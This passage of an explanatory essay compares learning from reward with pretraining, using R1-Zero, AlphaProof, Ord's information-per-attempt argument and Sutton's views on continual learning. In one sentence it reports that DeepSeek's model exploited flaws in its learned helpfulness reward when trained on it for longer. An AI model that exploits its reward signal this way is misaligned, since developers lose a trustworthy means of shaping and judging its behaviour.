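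Games also have the advantage that even terrible players produce a result. When two random players play Go, one of them wins, so the network has something to learn from the first game on. By contrast, a network with random parameters outputs gibberish when given a mathematics question. With a vocabulary of 250,000 entries, its chance of writing even five particular tokens in a row is about one in 10^27, so it would never earn a reward and could not improve.

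Silver and Sutton acknowledge that the game-playing systems of those years never progressed from simulators to open-ended problems. Even within games, DeepMind trained a separate AlphaZero for each game.

### Reward on top of pretraining

*DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025) describes R1-Zero, an experimental model that DeepSeek made by applying reinforcement learning directly to DeepSeek-V3, a base model pretrained on web text, without first training it on examples of good reasoning. DeepSeek gave the model problems in mathematics, programming and logic whose answers a program could check. It rewarded the model for getting the final answer right and for marking off its reasoning in the required format.

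For each problem, the model wrote 16 attempts. The training program then compared each attempt with the rest of the group:

score = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right and get a reward of 1, the others get 0, and all have the correct format. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the right attempts more likely and the tokens in the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 attempts fail, they all score zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

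The formula shows why a model's initial success rate matters so much. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time has an 81% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, but the chance falls to 1.6% if it solves the problem once in a thousand tries. Patel makes the same argument in *The data black hole at the center of AI* and says this is why developers also need huge amounts of expert material in every field they care about.

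R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, making 16 attempts at each of 32 problems per step. In total it made about 5.3 million attempts at some 208,000 different problems. Its score on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. When it answered each question 16 times and gave its most common answer, it scored 86.7%. Its answers also got longer without any instruction to write more, and it increasingly wrote "wait" and went back over its work.

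But the model sometimes switched between English and Chinese in the middle of a solution, and it was poor at writing and general questions. To make the public version, R1, DeepSeek collected thousands of examples of readable reasoning and added rewards for helpfulness and safety. The helpfulness reward came from another neural network, trained on 66,000 comparisons that DeepSeek-V3 had judged. DeepSeek used these rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training on them led the model to exploit their flaws.

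R1-Zero is strong evidence that reward can produce skill in reasoning without human demonstrations of it. It is much weaker evidence about learning without human text, since the base model had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens and could already solve some of the problems. Researchers also dispute how much of the skill was new. Yang Yue and colleagues reported in 2025 that several base models, given hundreds of attempts at each problem, solved at least as many problems as versions trained with reinforcement learning. If so, training had mainly made the model more likely to find a solution on the first try, which is still very useful when nobody can check hundreds of attempts.

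### The strongest results still start from text

Silver and Sutton's main example outside games is AlphaProof, DeepMind's program for writing proofs that a computer can check. It was trained on about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, and then generated 100 million more by trial and error. It helped DeepMind reach silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. The proof checker determines automatically and exactly whether a proof is correct, just as the rules of Go determine who won a game. But AlphaProof contained a pretrained language model, so unlike AlphaZero, it didn't start from scratch.

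The same applies to the mathematical results of 2026, which came from pretrained models that then went through a great deal of reinforcement learning. No system that learned without human text has publicly shown comparable general ability. Jang's Go program repeats an old success at lower cost, and the grid patterns described earlier gave networks only a modest head start before they trained on ordinary text.

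Investors are funding a test of a purer approach. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that Silver's start-up is valued at $5 billion and wants to build superintelligence with the methods of the game-playing programs. The start-up will train its systems on Google's computers with NVIDIA's Vera Rubin chips, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*. Both reports cover staff and computing power rather than results.

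Sutton and a former student, Khurram Javed, founded a company called Oak Lab in July 2026. The company's design would let a system set itself small problems, learn a skill for solving each one, and combine those skills to plan in large steps. According to a report that month by the Chinese news site ScienceNet, Sutton said that nobody could build the full design yet and that artificial general intelligence might take 5, 10 or even 20 years.

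### One bit after a long attempt

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Toby Ord argues that reward gives a model very little information. He compares how much a model can learn per token in pretraining and in training on reward. In pretraining, the model is corrected on every token. Picking one entry from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits, which is the most an untrained model can learn from a single token. Later in training, the model can already predict much of the text, and Ord estimates that it learns about 3 bits per token.

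With a reward for success or failure, the model may write thousands of tokens before it receives anything. If it succeeds with probability p, the result carries on average

information in bits = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

| Chance of success | Information per attempt |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit |
| 10% or 90% | 0.47 bits |
| 1% or 99% | 0.08 bits |

An attempt of 10,000 tokens therefore yields at most one bit, while pretraining on the same number of tokens offers about 30,000 bits. The gap grows as developers train models on longer tasks. A software task that takes a million tokens still yields at most one bit, compared with about three million from pretraining.

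Ord warns that these are upper limits, and the limit for pretraining is especially generous because most of the loss on text is irreducible. For the 73-billion-parameter model discussed earlier, the refitted Chinchilla formula gives a reducible loss of only 0.157 nats per token, or about 0.2 bits. The 10,000 tokens would then contain roughly 2,300 useful bits instead of 30,000, which is still far more than one bit.

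A bit of reward can also be far more useful than a bit of text. R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts yielded at most 5.3 million bits about whether its answers were right, or two thirds of a megabyte. At Ord's figure of 3 bits per token, the base model's pretraining text contained 5.6 terabytes of information, about 8 million times as much. Yet R1-Zero's AIME score rose by 62 points during this training. Whether a solution works is nearly always relevant to the task, as Ord points out, while the exact wording of a hasty forum comment hardly ever is.

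Developers can get more out of each attempt by giving partial credit, and AlphaGo Zero shows how a richer signal can help. Its search produced better probabilities for every legal move in every position, so training didn't have to rely on the final result to identify which of some 200 moves had won the game. R1-Zero had that problem, because its training gave every token in a successful attempt the same credit, including any that were irrelevant or wrong.

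Ord explains the success of reinforcement learning by arguing that it makes models very good at what they practise, though the gains spread less to other subjects than those from pretraining. Pretraining improved models' knowledge of every subject, including fashion advice and Ming dynasty history, whether or not the developers cared about it. DeepMind once had an agent that was superhuman at Go but couldn't play noughts and crosses against a child. R1-Zero's poor writing fits this pattern.

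OpenAI's Pachocki is more hopeful. In a 2026 interview, *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code* (The Transcript Desk), he says that skill in mathematical reasoning definitely carries over to AI research and that the company has seen encouraging signs in fields where answers are harder to check, but he gives no measurements. Outsiders can't easily test Ord's idea, because companies don't publish which tasks they train their models on.

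### How much compute and human work it takes

Reinforcement learning took a small share of the computation in early reasoning models. Even if every R1-Zero attempt had run to the maximum length, the model would have generated about 210 billion tokens. Generating and training on those tokens would have taken 6 × 10^22 FLOP by the rules used earlier, or about 2% of the computation used to pretrain the base model. The share of chip time would have been higher, because chips generate text less efficiently than they train on it.

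The share has grown a lot since then. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it presented a chart showing reinforcement learning using about as much compute as pretraining. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish their shares. When asked how OpenAI divides its compute, Pachocki said only that the company reserves a large part for the methods that scale best.

Reinforcement learning also depends on human knowledge. People have to find problems, supply correct answers and write marking schemes for work that a program can't check. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel says that companies selling such material already earn billions of dollars a year. He also says that models make hundreds to thousands of attempts at each task. R1-Zero averaged only about 26 attempts per problem, but newer models practise on longer and harder tasks.

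### Learning after release

People keep learning on the job, but a released language model's parameters stay fixed until its developer trains it again. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton finds it absurd to expect expertise from something that no longer learns. He and Javed argue that the world is far more complex than any mind or simulator, so every learner needs to adapt to the part of the world it encounters. Javed gives the example of a drone that navigates by echoes, as a bat does. Engineers would have to work out how such flight works before they could generate artificial training data for it, whereas the drone could learn by flying.

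Their interviewer objected that some self-driving car companies train mostly in simulators. Javed answered that teams of engineers have to keep correcting those simulators, and that a system should build and correct its own. Sutton calls synthetic data "a big mistake". That is too strong as a description of current practice, since synthetic text helped models get more from scarce data in several of the experiments described earlier, but he is concerned with what limits progress in the long run.

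Training a network continually is difficult because new lessons can overwrite old ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting, and because networks can lose the ability to learn at all. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained networks on long sequences of image-recognition tasks and showed that the networks gradually became worse at learning new ones. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, preserved the ability to learn by repeatedly resetting a small number of the least useful units to random values. Sutton now says that similar ideas can completely cure forgetting as well. Oak Lab aims to build a system with a trillion parameters that keeps learning on 20 watts, about the power of a brain, but has not yet done so.

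Pachocki thinks the industry is already working on the problem. He counts learning within a prompt as continual learning, and says reinforcement learning teaches models to do it better. He also says that learning within a prompt needs less data than reinforcement learning. However, what a model learns this way is still lost once the prompt is gone.

### Trial and error in people and machines

Machines need many more attempts than people to learn from trial and reward. A Go professional who plays five games a day for 20 years plays 36,500 games. After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook the program that had beaten Lee Sedol. If it played at a steady pace, it had played about 2.5 million games by then, nearly 70 times as many as the professional. In mathematics, a keen student might work through 10,000 problems before a competition. R1-Zero made 530 times as many attempts, after pretraining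 on more mathematics than any student could read.

One reason is that people get much more than one bit of information from a failure. A student who gets a wrong answer can look for the line where the mistake happened, ask a teacher and remember the mistake next time. R1-Zero's training program recorded only that the attempt had failed.

Machines can learn by trial and reward in less time than people. AlphaZero went from random moves to beating Stockfish at chess in four hours, because thousands of chips could play at once. This only works where attempts are quick, cheap and harmless. A program can't shorten a five-year drug trial to an afternoon, and a robot that falls over while learning needs repairs.

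Comparing AlphaGo Zero with a single professional is also misleading, because the professional starts with teachers and a library of other people's games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues point out that humankind accumulated its knowledge of Go from millions of games over thousands of years. Compared with that, AlphaGo Zero's few million games were not obviously a wasteful way to rediscover much of that knowledge and go beyond it.

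Sutton claims that imitation plays little part in natural learning. Babies wave their arms without being shown how, he says, and squirrels manage without school. Patel responds by citing the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's work on seal hunting in the Arctic. Hunting the seals and preparing the meat safely takes so many steps that nobody could work them all out alone, so the young have to copy their elders. Sutton accepts this but calls imitation a small addition to trial and error. In Go, at least, imitation seems to add a lot, because studying other people's games means a professional needs only tens of thousands of games instead of millions.
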